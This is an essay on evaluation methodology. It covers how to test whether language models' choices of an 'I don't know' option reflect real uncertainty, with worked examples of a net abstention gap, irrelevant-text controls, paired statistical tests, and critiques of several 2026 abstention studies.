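A real model can respond to the content of questions and still choose "Unknown" about as often as slot preference alone would produce. The three models that Ling and colleagues tested chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the true/false questions on average, close to the one-third that slot preference alone would produce with three options. Moving the option changed the rate by at most 4.1 percentage points for any model and data set, so the average over all three slots must also have been near one-third. But the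 models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on questions for which it was the correct answer, so they were clearly responding to content.

Ovcharov found something similar in a larger set of 8,128 exam questions, chosen because Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 could not reliably answer them from the options alone. Nova Pro scored 23.2% on these without seeing the questions, slightly below chance, but it picked the same option as Haiku 50.4% of the time. If the two models had chosen only by their preferences for certain answer positions, they would have agreed on about 26% of questions. The text of the options evidently often led both models to the same wrong answers.

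The individual rates therefore matter as well as their sum. If a model ignores content, it should pick "I like tea" in each slot as often as it picks "I don't know" there, and its accuracy in the forced-choice run should be close to chance.

### The net abstention gap

The abstention gap measures whether a model abstains on the right questions, which the sum-to-one test does not, but slot preferences can inflate the gap. To account for this, the evaluator subtracts the gap measured with the irrelevant text from the gap measured with the IDK text. The result is the *net abstention gap*.

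Two hypothetical models each get 120 of 200 questions right and 80 wrong in the forced-choice run. The counts below are averages over the five slots, and the percentages are rounded.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses "I don't know" on the 80 it got wrong | 30 (37.5%) | 30 (37.5%) |
| Chooses "I don't know" on the 120 it got right | 10 (8.3%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| Abstention gap | 29.2 points | 29.2 points |
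| Chooses the irrelevant text on the 80 it got wrong | 20 (25.0%) | 2 (2.5%) |
| Chooses the irrelevant text on the 120 it got right | 5 (4.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Gap with the irrelevant text | 20.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Net abstention gap | 8.3 points | 27.5 points |

The two models look identical in the IDK runs but differ when the option reads "I like tea". Model A still picks it mostly on the questions it got wrong, so most of its abstention gap doesn't depend on the words "I don't know", while nearly all of Model B's gap does.

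The net gap is also the difference between the text's effects on the two groups of questions. For Model A, changing "I like tea" to "I don't know" adds 10 choices of that option among the 80 questions it got wrong (12.5%) and 5 among the 120 it got right (4.2%), again a difference of 8.3 points. Lucky guesses in the forced-choice run shrink both gaps by the same proportion, so they make the net gap smaller but can't create one.

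The evaluator should calculate the net gap for each slot before averaging. If we ignore lucky guesses, the model whose near-ties are decided by the slot has a net gap of 100 points in the last slot and zero in the other four. The average of 20 points would suggest weak self-knowledge in every layout, but the model abstains perfectly in one layout and never in the others.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. If the IDK text raises a model's rate of selecting the option by 15 points in the last slot and lowers it by 15 in the first, the average change is zero although the text matters in both. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether changing one trait of a simulated person, such as their appetite for risk, also changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. They measured the size of the shift separately for each option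 order and set of labels before averaging, so opposite shifts could not cancel out.

If the evaluator averages the sizes of the shifts, ignoring direction, random variation will always make the average greater than zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one remedy, a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model. For this evaluation, the evaluator would run the same text in the same slot twice and measure how much the choices differ by chance.

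Subtraction also assumes that each choice has one cause. Suppose Model A is unsure on 30 of the 80 questions and would choose "I don't know" on all of them, but on 20 of those it would also have chosen whatever option was in that slot. Uncertainty is enough to explain all 30 choices, but subtraction attributes only 10 to the text. The net gap can therefore understate a model's self-knowledge when uncertainty and slot preference affect the same questions.

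### Choosing the irrelevant text

The irrelevant text should resemble "I don't know" in everything except meaning. A single word such as "Triangular" differs from it in length and grammar, and a model might avoid it for either reason. "I like tea" is closer because it is also a short, casual first-person statement. Lee and Son (2026) took a similar precaution with whole prompts in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. They used padding and length-matched prompts to check whether models struggled with a hundred options because of the number of options or the length of the prompt, and found that the number of options was the main problem.

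The text must also not be a possible answer. "Danube" is unsuitable for the Tbilisi question because it is another wrong river. "Cerulean" would be a poor choice for a question about pigments, and "I like tea" for one about a character's habits. Phrases such as "No comment", "Pass" or "It depends" don't work for any question, because a model could reasonably use them to express uncertainty.

Even seemingly harmless text can have large effects. Choi and colleagues used "I know the answer" as the extra option on a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions. Accuracy for Mistral-7B fell from 46.4% to 9.7%, far below blind guessing, although two other models scored about the same or higher. The evaluator can check for such disruption by comparing the irrelevant-text runs with the forced-choice run. On questions where the model picks an ordinary answer in both, it should usually pick the same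 one.

Several irrelevant texts are better than one. An evaluator might use "I like tea", "It is raining" and "We sold the car", assigning each to a third of the questions and keeping a question's text the same as the option moves through all five slots. If the model picks one text much more often than the others, that text probably has some unintended appeal. If the rates at which the model picks the three texts differ from one another as much as they differ from the rate for "I don't know", the comparison provides little evidence about uncertainty.

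A model that reads the options should almost never pick a control text like "I like tea". A rate near zero is therefore a good baseline, and the control text doesn't have to attract exactly 20% of the choices.

### Comparing the runs question by question

Each question appears in every run, so the evaluator can compare a model's choices on the same question when the option's text changes. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing question-level differences like these. Paired comparisons are usually more precise than comparing two overall rates, because question difficulty is the same on both sides.

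McNemar's test is the standard method for paired yes-or-no results. Take a single slot, and let *b* be the number of questions on which the model picks the extra option only when it reads "I don't know". Let *c* be the number on which it picks the option only when it has the irrelevant text. Questions with the same outcome both times drop out. If the text made no difference, each of the remaining *b* + *c* questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, gives the exact two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven:

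*p* = 2 × Σ C(*b* + *c*, *i*) × (1/2)^(*b* + *c*), summed from *i* = 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*.

The totals for Model A aren't enough to calculate this. Suppose its counts in the last slot match the averages in the table, and that the 20 wrong questions on which it chose "I like tea" are all among the 30 on which it chose "I don't know". Then *b* is 10, *c* is 0 and *p* is about 0.002. If only 12 of the 20 are among the 30, *b* is 18, *c* is 8 and *p* is about 0.08. The evidence that the text matters is much weaker in the second case, even though the selection rates are the same. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each question.

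When few questions change, the exact test is safer than an approximation. The median number of changed questions in *Lost in the Request* was 18, and 20 of the 114 comparisons had fewer than 10. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses the exact test below 25 changed questions and an approximation above that. The exact test is slightly too cautious, which reduced power (the chance of detecting a real difference) by about 3 percentage points in simulations in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026).

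Because the net gap combines four rates and McNemar's test compares only two, the evaluator can use a bootstrap for the net gap instead. This draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the net gap. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps give an interval. All eleven results for a question must stay together in each draw because they are not independent. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) uses this kind of bootstrap for a similar difference between differences.

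A simpler normal approximation gives rough intervals for the invented models. It treats the counts as if they came from a single slot and assumes that a model chose "I don't know" on every question where it chose the irrelevant text. The 95% interval is about 0 to 16 points for Model A and 16 to 39 points for Model B. If only 12 of Model A's 20 wrong questions and 2 of its 5 right ones overlap, its interval widens to −5 to 22 points. Narrowing Model A's interval to 5 points either side of the estimate would take about 520 questions with full overlap and about 1,400 with the smaller overlap.

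Related questions should be resampled as a group in the bootstrap. Many of Han's questions came from shared templates, with only details such as the social group changed. Two differences between models seemed reliable when Han treated the questions as independent, but both became uncertain when Han resampled whole templates. Repeated replies to the same question should also be kept together. Averaging them reduces noise, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining paired analysis with averaging can detect differences several times smaller.

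The crossed design also raises the chance of a false alarm, because testing the effect of the text in five slots, separately for wrong and right questions, takes ten tests per model. Holm's method corrects for this by ranking the *p*-values. The smallest has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. Model A's *p*-value of 0.002 would pass if it were the smallest of the ten.

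Chandrahas applies the correction to every comparison, including those an author might leave out of the report. In a published ranking of nine models, this left three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models statistically unclear. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, an October 2026 study of medical exam questions, combined exact McNemar tests, a bootstrap over questions and Holm's correction. An evaluator can also reduce the problem by choosing one main result in advance, such as the net gap averaged over all slots.

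Showing that a slot makes no difference requires a different kind of test, because a high *p*-value may just mean that there were too few questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which shuffled the answers in a law school admission test, used an equivalence test with a margin of 2 percentage points. To pass such a test, the data must rule out any difference larger than the margin. Similarly, *Answer First, Reason Later* treats an interval that includes zero but extends beyond 3 points as inconclusive. By that standard, Model A's interval from −5 to 22 points doesn't show that the text had no effect.

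### When the irrelevant option stands in for "unknown"

The main weakness of the net abstention gap is that a model may use the irrelevant option to express real uncertainty, because it is the only option that isn't a proper answer when "I don't know" is missing. One model that Ling and colleagues tested wrote that it would choose "Cerulean", the irrelevant option, "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

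Suppose Model A is unsure about 30 of the 80 questions it got wrong, and it chooses "I don't know" on all 30 when it can. When "I like tea" replaces that option, the model chooses it as a stand-in on 20 of them and guesses on the other 10. The abstention gap of 29.2 points now comes from real uncertainty, but subtracting the 20.8-point gap with the irrelevant text removes most of it. The remaining 8.3 points are the same net gap we would see if the model simply tended to choose the last option on hard questions.

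A large net gap is therefore more informative than a small one. Model B's gap of 27.5 points shows that the words "I don't know" affect its answers, mainly on questions it gets wrong. Model A's gap of 8.3 points could mean that it has little self-knowledge or that it used a stand-in.

Comparing how often a model chooses "I like tea" in each slot can help separate these causes. A model that tends to pick the last option will choose it mostly when it is last, while a model that uses it as a stand-in for "I don't know" should choose it at similar rates in every slot. But a model that picks the odd one out on hard questions would also choose it at similar rates in every slot, so the comparison can't distinguish that habit from use as a stand-in.

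The evaluator can also offer both texts at once. The Tbilisi question would then have six options: the four rivers, "I don't know" and "I like tea". The evaluator asks it twice, swapping the last two options the second time. A model that had used "I like tea" as a substitute for "I don't know" should now choose "I don't know". A model that picks the last slot will choose whichever text is there. If Model A chose "I don't know" on about 30 of the 80 wrong questions in both orders and "I like tea" on almost none, a preference for the last slot could not explain its choices.

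That result would still not prove that Model A was uncertain. A model that tends to pick odd options might choose "I don't know" because it is the more sensible of the two. The rates are also hard to compare with those from the main design, because a sixth option can change how a model treats the rest of the list. Choi and colleagues added identical "I don't know" options to school science questions and ignored any choice of them. Accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 65.3% with one such option to 70.2% with two and 72.4% with four, while accuracy for Bloomz-7b1 fell from 48.8% with one to 43.9% with four.

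## What happened when the option's text was replaced

Ling and colleagues' experiments with "Triangular" and "Cerulean" come close to the irrelevant-text control. Their main questions were logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a list of facts makes a conclusion true or false. Some puzzles came from FLD, a synthetic data set built from formal logic, and the rest from FOLIO, which states its facts in ordinary language. From each set, the researchers took 500 puzzles whose conclusions the facts prove or disprove, half true and half false, and 300 whose conclusions the facts leave undecided. They also took 500 questions from each of four tests with four options per question: ARC-Challenge (school science), MedQA (medical licensing), MMLU (general exams) and LogiQA (logical reasoning from Chinese civil-service exams).

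Most of the experiments used three lightweight commercial models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A partner company hosted them on its own hardware. Ling and colleagues report that these copies perform very differently from the public versions, so the results may not carry over to the public versions. To study the effects of training and model size, the researchers used two open model families, Olmo and Gemma.

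The table gives a main result from each of the ten experiments. It covers only puzzles whose facts determine the answer, so "Unknown" is always wrong. The result on layers is for Olmo, and the others are for the three commercial models.

| Experiment | Main result |
|---|---|
| Offer only "True" and "False" | 79.4% correct |
| Add "Unknown" | Models chose it on 34.5% of puzzles, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points |
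| Put the letters A to C in front of the three choices | Abstention rate moved by at most 6.3 points |
| Replace "Unknown" with a synonym or a random word | Random words moved the rate by at most 6.2 points |
| After an abstention, ask again without "Unknown" | 66.1% correct |
| After an abstention, ask the model for its reason | 94.6% to 100% of replies blamed the puzzle |
| Compare the written reasoning with and without "Unknown" | On abstentions, 40.6% of the reasoning pointed to the right answer and 37.4% to the wrong one |
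| Track the word "Unknown" through a model's layers | Its probability rose sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers |
| Ask the abstained puzzles three more times | 66.1% drew an abstention every time |
| Vary difficulty, randomness, size, training and the option's position | Moving the option changed the rate by at most 4.1 points |

The figure 66.1% appears twice by coincidence.

### Why the models chose a random word

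The abstention rate barely depended on the option's text. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word changed the rate by 2.5 percentage points on average. After correction for multiple tests, "Cerulean" was chosen slightly less often than "Unknown" in two of the six combinations of model and data set, and "Triangular" made no detectable difference in any of them. The synonyms "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" also made no detectable difference, although "Indeterminate" describes the puzzle and "I don't know" describes the model.

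The models chose "Unknown" about as often when it came first or second as when it came last, so a preference for the last option, which would produce the same result, can't explain much of it.

The prompt's wording is a simpler explanation for these choices than position bias. When "Triangular" replaced "Unknown", the instructions still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model that judged a puzzle undetermined had only "Triangular" left to choose. A person given the same instructions and options would probably choose it too. One model's remark about using "Cerulean" as a placeholder also suggests that the random word had taken on the meaning of "Unknown". Choosing irrelevant text therefore doesn't prove position bias.

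Ling and colleagues agree that the models treated the random word as a placeholder. They also make the stronger claim that the presence of an extra option is enough to trigger abstention, an effect they call "abstention inflation". The evidence for this is weaker, because the instructions changed along with the options. The prompt asked whether the conclusion was "true or false" when "Unknown" was not offered, and added "or undetermined" when it was. To separate the two changes, they could have kept the "true or false" instruction and offered "Triangular" as a third choice. If the models had still chosen it on a third of the puzzles, the extra option alone would have been the likely cause.

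Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that such instructions can strongly affect accuracy. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, gave older models puzzles from the same two data sets, with "Unknown" always available. One prompt explained what each of the three labels meant, and another only listed them. Without the explanations, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63% to 12% on puzzles that the given facts settle and rose from 27% to 70% on puzzles they leave open. The effect varied by model, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet both figures rose by only about five points.

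### How many answers the models knew

After each abstention, Ling and colleagues sent a follow-up message that withdrew "Unknown" and made the model choose "True" or "False". The models were right 66.1% of the time. Blind guessing would have given 50%, so they seem to have known some of the answers. To estimate how many, suppose that a model knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest. The share it gets right is

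P = α + (1 − α)/2

and therefore α = 2P − 1. With P at 66.1%, α is about 32%. The estimate rests on roughly 1,035 abstentions, which gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 38%.

The same reasoning works for questions with *k* options, where a blind guess is right with probability 1/*k*:

α = (P − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

The two invented models from the start each got 120 of 200 four-option questions right in the forced-choice run and abstained on 60. The one that favours the last slot had answered 36 of those 60 correctly, so P is 60% and α is about 47%. The estimate of α for all 200 questions is the same, so the model did no better at abstaining on questions it didn't know than if it had abstained at random. The model that abstains when unsure had answered only 12 of its 60 correctly. Its P is 20%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, and the formula gives an α of about −7%. A small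 negative value like this is no sign that the model knew any of the answers.

The formula assumes that a model always gives an answer it knows and guesses evenly when it doesn't. Real models break the second assumption in two ways:

- **Misconceptions.** A model may be confident and wrong. If it reliably gets a share β of the questions wrong for this reason, the formula returns α − β/(*k* − 1), which is too low. With two options, 40% known and 8% misconceived would also give 32%.
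- **Partial knowledge.** A model may lean towards the right answer without knowing it. If it had a 66% chance of being right on every abstained puzzle, the formula would still give 32%, although it knew none of the answers outright. On a four-option question, a model that can rule out two wrong choices and guesses between the others is right half the time, which the formula converts into 33% known.

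Ling and colleagues call their 32% figure a strict lower bound. This is correct if misconceptions are the only problem, but not if partial knowledge is common.

The follow-up message is another reason for caution. It came after the model's first attempt and included an instruction to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes" and a statement that objective reasoning could settle the question. Unlike in an ordinary forced-choice run, the models therefore had a second try, their earlier reasoning to build on, and an assurance that an answer existed.

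The main results also allow an estimate of α without the follow-up. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 points and led the models to abstain on 34.5% of puzzles. If their other answers stayed the same, the models had been right on 19.8/34.5, or about 57%, of the abstained puzzles when only "True" and "False" were available. That gives an α of about 15%, half the published estimate. Across the six combinations of model and data set, each additional 10 points of abstention was associated with a loss of 5.6 points of accuracy, which also suggests that α is lower than published.

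Pooling also hides a large difference between the combinations. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4% of the FLD puzzles, accounting for about a third of all abstentions. In the follow-up, it got only 52.5% of these puzzles right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other five combinations together had a follow-up accuracy of about 73%, for an α of roughly 46%. So some of the models may have abstained on many questions they could have answered, while GPT-5.4-nano could have answered few of the FLD puzzles it abstained on, except by guessing.

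### Whether the abstentions carried information

If the models were right on 66.1% of the abstained puzzles and on 79.4% of all puzzles, they must have been right on about 86% of the rest:

(79.4 − 0.345 × 66.1) / 0.655 ≈ 86

The models therefore abstained more often on puzzles they found hard. The table compares this calculation with one that uses the 57% estimate and converts both into an abstention gap.

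| | Using the follow-up | Using the drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on abstained puzzles | 66% | 57% |
| Accuracy on the other puzzles | 86% | 91% |
| Abstention rate where the forced answer was right | 29% | 25% |
| Abstention rate where the forced answer was wrong | 57% | 71% |
| Abstention gap | 28 points | 46 points |

Because of lucky guesses, even a perfectly self-aware model with the same accuracy would have a gap of about 74 points. These gaps are substantial relative to that maximum. But the random-word runs had similar abstention rates and might well have had similar gaps, so the net abstention gap could be close to zero.

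Ling and colleagues regard GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD as their clearest evidence against genuine uncertainty. The model answered 61.9% of the puzzles correctly with two options, yet abstained on 69.4% when it could. But many of those correct answers would have been lucky guesses. By the same 2P − 1 formula, the model knew an estimated 24% of the answers and was guessing on the other 76%, so its abstention rate was slightly lower than a perfectly self-aware model's would be. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their other example, answered 78.4% of the puzzles correctly and abstained on 42.4%. By the formula, it was guessing on about 43%.

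These matches are only in the number of abstentions, so a model could match while abstaining on the wrong puzzles. But GPT-5.4-nano's near-chance result in the follow-up suggests that most of its abstentions were on puzzles it had no answer to.

Other results fit either account. Abstention rose with the number of steps a proof needed (rank correlation 0.32), as expected if models abstain when they are unsure. But the rate could exceed 20% on puzzles that took only one to three steps. Models also tended to abstain on the same puzzles again. Of these puzzles, 66.1% drew three further abstentions, compared with the 8.2% Ling and colleagues would expect if every puzzle had the same chance of an abstention. This rules out random noise, but a model with real gaps in its ability would also abstain repeatedly on the same puzzles.

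In FLD and FOLIO, "Unknown" is the correct answer when the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, so it is closer to "cannot be determined" than to "I don't know". A model can choose it with complete confidence, even when it is wrong because it has overlooked a step in a proof. The models' 85.1% abstention rate on open puzzles therefore does not by itself show self-knowledge.

In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) try to separate these uses of the label. They call an "Unknown" answer genuine when the facts leave the conclusion open, and epistemic when the facts settle it but the model abstains through uncertainty, instability or caution. On 204 FOLIO puzzles in formal notation, GPT-5.2 chose "Unknown" for 88.4% of the open puzzles and 41.5% of the settled ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it for 81.2%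 and 72.6%, so its "Unknown" answers were a poor guide to which puzzles were open. Neither model could reason in writing before answering, and both would probably have done better if they could.

As a remedy, the researchers asked the model about both a conclusion and its negation. If one is true, the other is false, and if the facts leave one open, they leave the other open too. When the answers didn't settle the matter, the researchers asked the model to reconsider any "Unknown", since a firm answer to one version could settle the other. If both were still "Unknown", they asked two narrower yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.2's abstention rate on settled puzzles fell to 36.3% and Claude's to 53.3%, and overall accuracy rose by 4.4 and 6.8 points respectively. Some of the original abstentions were therefore unstable, since related questions could turn them into correct answers. However, Claude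 also wrongly gave a firm answer to 21 of the open puzzles, up from 13.

### The models' explanations and written reasoning

Ling and colleagues also asked the models why they had abstained. The models could answer either that the puzzle had been too difficult and they had given up, or that it was objectively unanswerable. They nearly always chose the second. The researchers conclude that models deny an answer exists even when they can find it.

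The question makes that reply hard to interpret. Because "Unknown" means that the facts leave the matter open, "objectively unanswerable" largely restates the original answer. "Objectively unanswerable" was also always option B, the last of two, so the experiment has the same weakness as one with an IDK option that never moves. The other option required the model to agree that it "gave up", which would be an odd way to describe reasoning to a mistaken conclusion. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of more than 3,500 questions to test whether models can tell an ambiguous question from one beyond their ability.

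For a more direct view, Ling and colleagues used an automatic classifier to identify which answer each piece of written reasoning supported. When "Unknown" became available, accuracy over all the settled puzzles fell by 19.8 points, but the share of reasoning that failed to support the right answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%. They take this to mean that the models often reason their way to the right answer and then override it at the end.

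That reading is less convincing for the puzzles where the models abstained. When the reasoning supported one answer, that answer was right 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and Ling and colleagues accept that an answer can't be recovered from every abstention. In the runs without "Unknown", when the reasoning on the same puzzles supported one answer, it was right 58% of the time. This is close to the 57% estimated from the drop in accuracy, and is another reason to think that the follow-up message helped the models.

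One of their examples shows how an abstention can follow from the model's reasoning. A FOLIO puzzle states that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The model must judge the conclusion that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The correct label is "False", because Jack must be human and, if "either ... or" excludes being both, he can't be a phone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing in the facts made Jack an iPhone and that he could be a human instead, and it answered "Uncertain", FOLIO's version of "Unknown".

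The model's reasoning supports "Uncertain", because it showed only that the facts don't prove the conclusion, not that they disprove it. Ling and colleagues treat this reasoning as a refutation that the final answer ignored. The model had either missed a step or read "either ... or" as allowing both, and under that reading "Uncertain" is correct.

Another example fits their account better. When GPT-5.4-nano had to choose "True" or "False", it linked five facts to prove that someone called Kendra is presidential. When "Unknown" was also an option, it wrote that no single fact supplied the link it needed, and stopped. The model could solve the puzzle but didn't. Such an abstention reflects neither the option's position nor a limit of the model's knowledge.

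### Layers, training and model size

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if it stopped at any one of them. Ling and colleagues did this for three versions of Olmo-3-7B, using one prompt that allowed only PROVED and DISPROVED and another that also allowed UNKNOWN. They measured the log-odds of UNKNOWN against the other two words. Allowing UNKNOWN had little effect until the last eight layers. By the final layer, it had raised the log-odds by 11.7 for a version fine-tuned on examples of instructions and good responses, 5.4 for the base model and 0.6 for a version trained by reinforcement learning. If these are natural logarithms, a rise of 11.7 multiplies the odds by about 120,000.

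The researchers interpret the late rise as overriding an answer that earlier layers already contain. They acknowledge that they never measured whether the middle layers favoured PROVED or DISPROVED, so their evidence for a hidden answer is indirect and relies on the follow-up experiment. They also could not use the probability of UNKNOWN to tell unnecessary abstentions from puzzles the model got wrong anyway, because the two groups differed by at most one unit of log-probability.

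The comparison is also weak because the second prompt contained the word UNKNOWN and explained when to choose it, while the first didn't mention it. Any model that follows instructions should give a word a higher probability once the prompt lists it as an answer. Running the same analysis with "Triangular" as the third word would show how much of the rise in UNKNOWN's probability comes from being listed.

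Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, also appeared to matter in four sizes of Gemma. In the two smaller sizes, the tuned versions were more accurate than the base versions but also abstained more. On FLD, each point of added accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of unnecessary abstention. In the two larger sizes, the tuned versions were still more accurate but abstained about as often as the base versions. The gap in abstention narrowed both because the tuned models abstained less as they grew and because the base models abstained more. Ling and colleagues' conclusion that size reduces the problem is therefore true of the tuned models but not the base models.

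The researchers suspect that the training examples are the cause. Some abstentions in the data are correct because the question has no answer, while others occur because the question is hard. Both end in the same words and receive the same reward, so a model may learn that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever a question looks difficult. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but didn't vary the training data to test it.

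### Results on ordinary multiple-choice questions

The result was very different for four-option questions. When Ling and colleagues added "E. Unknown" to these questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model chose the option on more than 7.4% of the questions in any of the four tests. They attribute the difference to the type of question. Lettered labels can't explain it, because adding letters to the true/false puzzles changed little.

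However, the puzzles and the four-option questions also differed in other ways. The puzzles' instructions mentioned an undetermined outcome, while the four-option prompt only told the model to select one of the given options. "Unknown" was also an accepted answer in the logic data sets, whereas every four-option question listed a correct answer. The researchers never tried "Triangular" or "Cerulean" on the four-option questions, so their finding about random words applies only to true/false puzzles.

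If anything, the models abstained too little here. The lowest forced-choice score on LogiQA was 50.6%. With four options, the formula gives an α of about 34%, so that model was probably guessing or mistaken on most of the questions. Abstaining instead of guessing would have meant abstaining on about 66% of the questions, but the abstention rate was at most 7.4%.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found similarly low rates in *Second Guess*. They inserted "I don't know" at a random place among four options and tested four small open models on four data sets. The models averaged about 60% accuracy without the option but rarely chose it when it was offered, and in several combinations of model and data set they never did. On one hard exam, a Qwen model switched 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different ordinary answer.

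The published averages imply that models changed about half of their wrong answers when the option appeared, compared with about 16% of their right ones, so Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal treat any change of answer as an abstention. Inserting the option also changed the position and letter of some other options, so part of the switching may be due to the new order. Still, a model's uncertainty can show in how it reacts to the option, even if it never selects it.

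Two papers tested explicit abstention options on medical questions. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) removed the correct answer from each question and offered "I abstain" as a choice, presented as a decision with clinical consequences. Models rarely chose it, even when they couldn't see the question. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that explicit abstention options consistently increased abstention and had far more effect than altering the input. The two findings are compatible, since an option can raise the abstention rate and still leave it too low.

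Replacing the text is also less informative when a model rarely chooses "I don't know". If it chooses that option on 2% of 500 questions, the evaluator has only 10 selections to compare with those made when the option has irrelevant text.

Choi and colleagues varied the text of an extra option on ordinary multiple-choice questions to reduce models' tendency to choose certain letters. They reasoned that a model that could express uncertainty would default to those letters less often. If so, "I don't know" should help more than a text that expresses no uncertainty, so they compared it with "None of the above" and "I know the answer". Their main comparison combines "I don't know" with a second technique, which switches off a few of the model's internal parameters, so the table uses their results for "I don't know" alone. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

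| Questions | Extra option | Llama-3-8B | Bloomz-7b1 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | No extra option | 52.3 | 43.9 | 67.4 |
| | "I don't know" | 60.7 | 48.9 | 69.8 |
| | "I know the answer" | 63.4 | 50.1 | 11.4 |
| General exams | No extra option | 41.8 | 28.0 | 46.4 |
| | "I don't know" | 47.3 | 29.5 | 48.6 |
| | "None of the above" | 42.4 | 26.5 | 48.0 |
| | "I know the answer" | 45.6 | 28.0 | 9.7 |
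| Common sense | No extra option | 65.4 | 58.5 | 63.6 |
| | "I don't know" | 67.4 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| | "I know the answer" | 67.9 | 67.6 | 5.1 |

For Llama-3-8B and Bloomz-7b1, "I know the answer" did better than "I don't know" on the science and common-sense questions and worse on the general exams. When the researchers combined "I don't know" with their second technique, it did better than "I know the answer" on all three sets for Llama-3-8B but still did worse on two for Bloomz-7b1. Because two statements with opposite meanings had similar benefits, most of the improvement is unlikely to have come from letting the models admit uncertainty. A longer list of options may itself weaken a model's preference for a particular letter.

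The meaning of the text did sometimes matter. "None of the above" helped less than "I don't know" with all three models, perhaps because it is a claim about the other options and so competes with them. On the general exams, Llama-3-8B's letter bias, measured by CKLD, fell from 0.589 to 0.487 with "None of the above", to 0.366 with "I know the answer", and to 0.321 with "I don't know".

Mistral-7B's collapse to 5.1% with "I know the answer" is harder to explain. The common-sense questions have five ordinary options, so a model that gave the same letter every time would score about 20%. A fault in reading or scoring the replies therefore seems more likely than a loss of knowledge. "I know the answer" is also a poor choice of irrelevant text, because it is about knowledge and a confident model could choose it as a true statement.

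Choi and colleagues report accuracy and bias but not how often the models chose the extra option with each text, because their method ignores those choices. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports selection rates for an earlier generation of models, with both "I don't know" and "None of the above" included in every list of options. All of the models chose either option on only a tiny share of questions.

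## Causes that both controls leave in place

Suppose a model chooses "I don't know" equally often in every slot and almost never chooses "I like tea". Neither the option's position nor the mere presence of an extra option can explain its abstentions. But its abstention rate also depends on how the evaluator words the option, how bad a wrong answer seems, and how readily the model uses this kind of option. Any of these can raise or lower the rate without a change in the model's self-knowledge.

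### The wording of the option

Two ways of declining can produce very different rates, as Fauzan and Surya found in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026). They tested five small open models that read images. They took 1,000 photographs and added simulated fog or murky water. They then drew a red box around one object in each, so that its position stayed visible, and asked what the object was, with four possible answers. In the fog, light of brightness *J* from an object at distance *z* reaches the camera as

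*I* = *J* × *t* + *B* × (1 − *t*), where *t* = e^(−3.912*z*/*V*)

Here *B* is the brightness of the fog and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which an object keeps only 2% of its contrast. The researchers used eight levels of visibility, from 250 metres down to about 2 metres.

Two further runs included a fifth option, always last and lettered E. In one run it read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and in the other "I don't know". The table gives accuracy without the extra option, and how often each model chose each wording on clear images and in fog with 7.8 metres of visibility.

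| Model | Accuracy in fog | "Too unclear", clear image | "Too unclear", fog | "I don't know", clear image | "I don't know", fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 1% | 85% | 0% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 2% | 97% | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 3% | 95% | 1% | 88% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 4% | 92% | 3% | 91% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 99% |

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the wording changed how thick the fog had to be before the model abstained. As visibility fell, its abstention rate reached the halfway mark at about 14 metres with the specific wording, but only at about 8 metres with "I don't know". Its accuracy was halfway down to chance at 12.4 metres. Between about 12 and 8 metres, the model given the "I don't know" option could therefore no longer recognise most objects but still named them. In murky water, it chose "I don't know" on at most 30% of questions,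 compared with up to 70% for the specific wording.

SmolVLM2 had the opposite problem. It chose "too unclear" on 96% of the clear images, although it correctly named 85% of the objects when it had to choose a name. That rate could hardly rise in fog, so the specific wording showed almost nothing about what the model could see. "I don't know" was more informative, because the rate of those answers roughly doubled between clear images and fog. An evaluator who used one wording for all five models would misjudge at least one of them.

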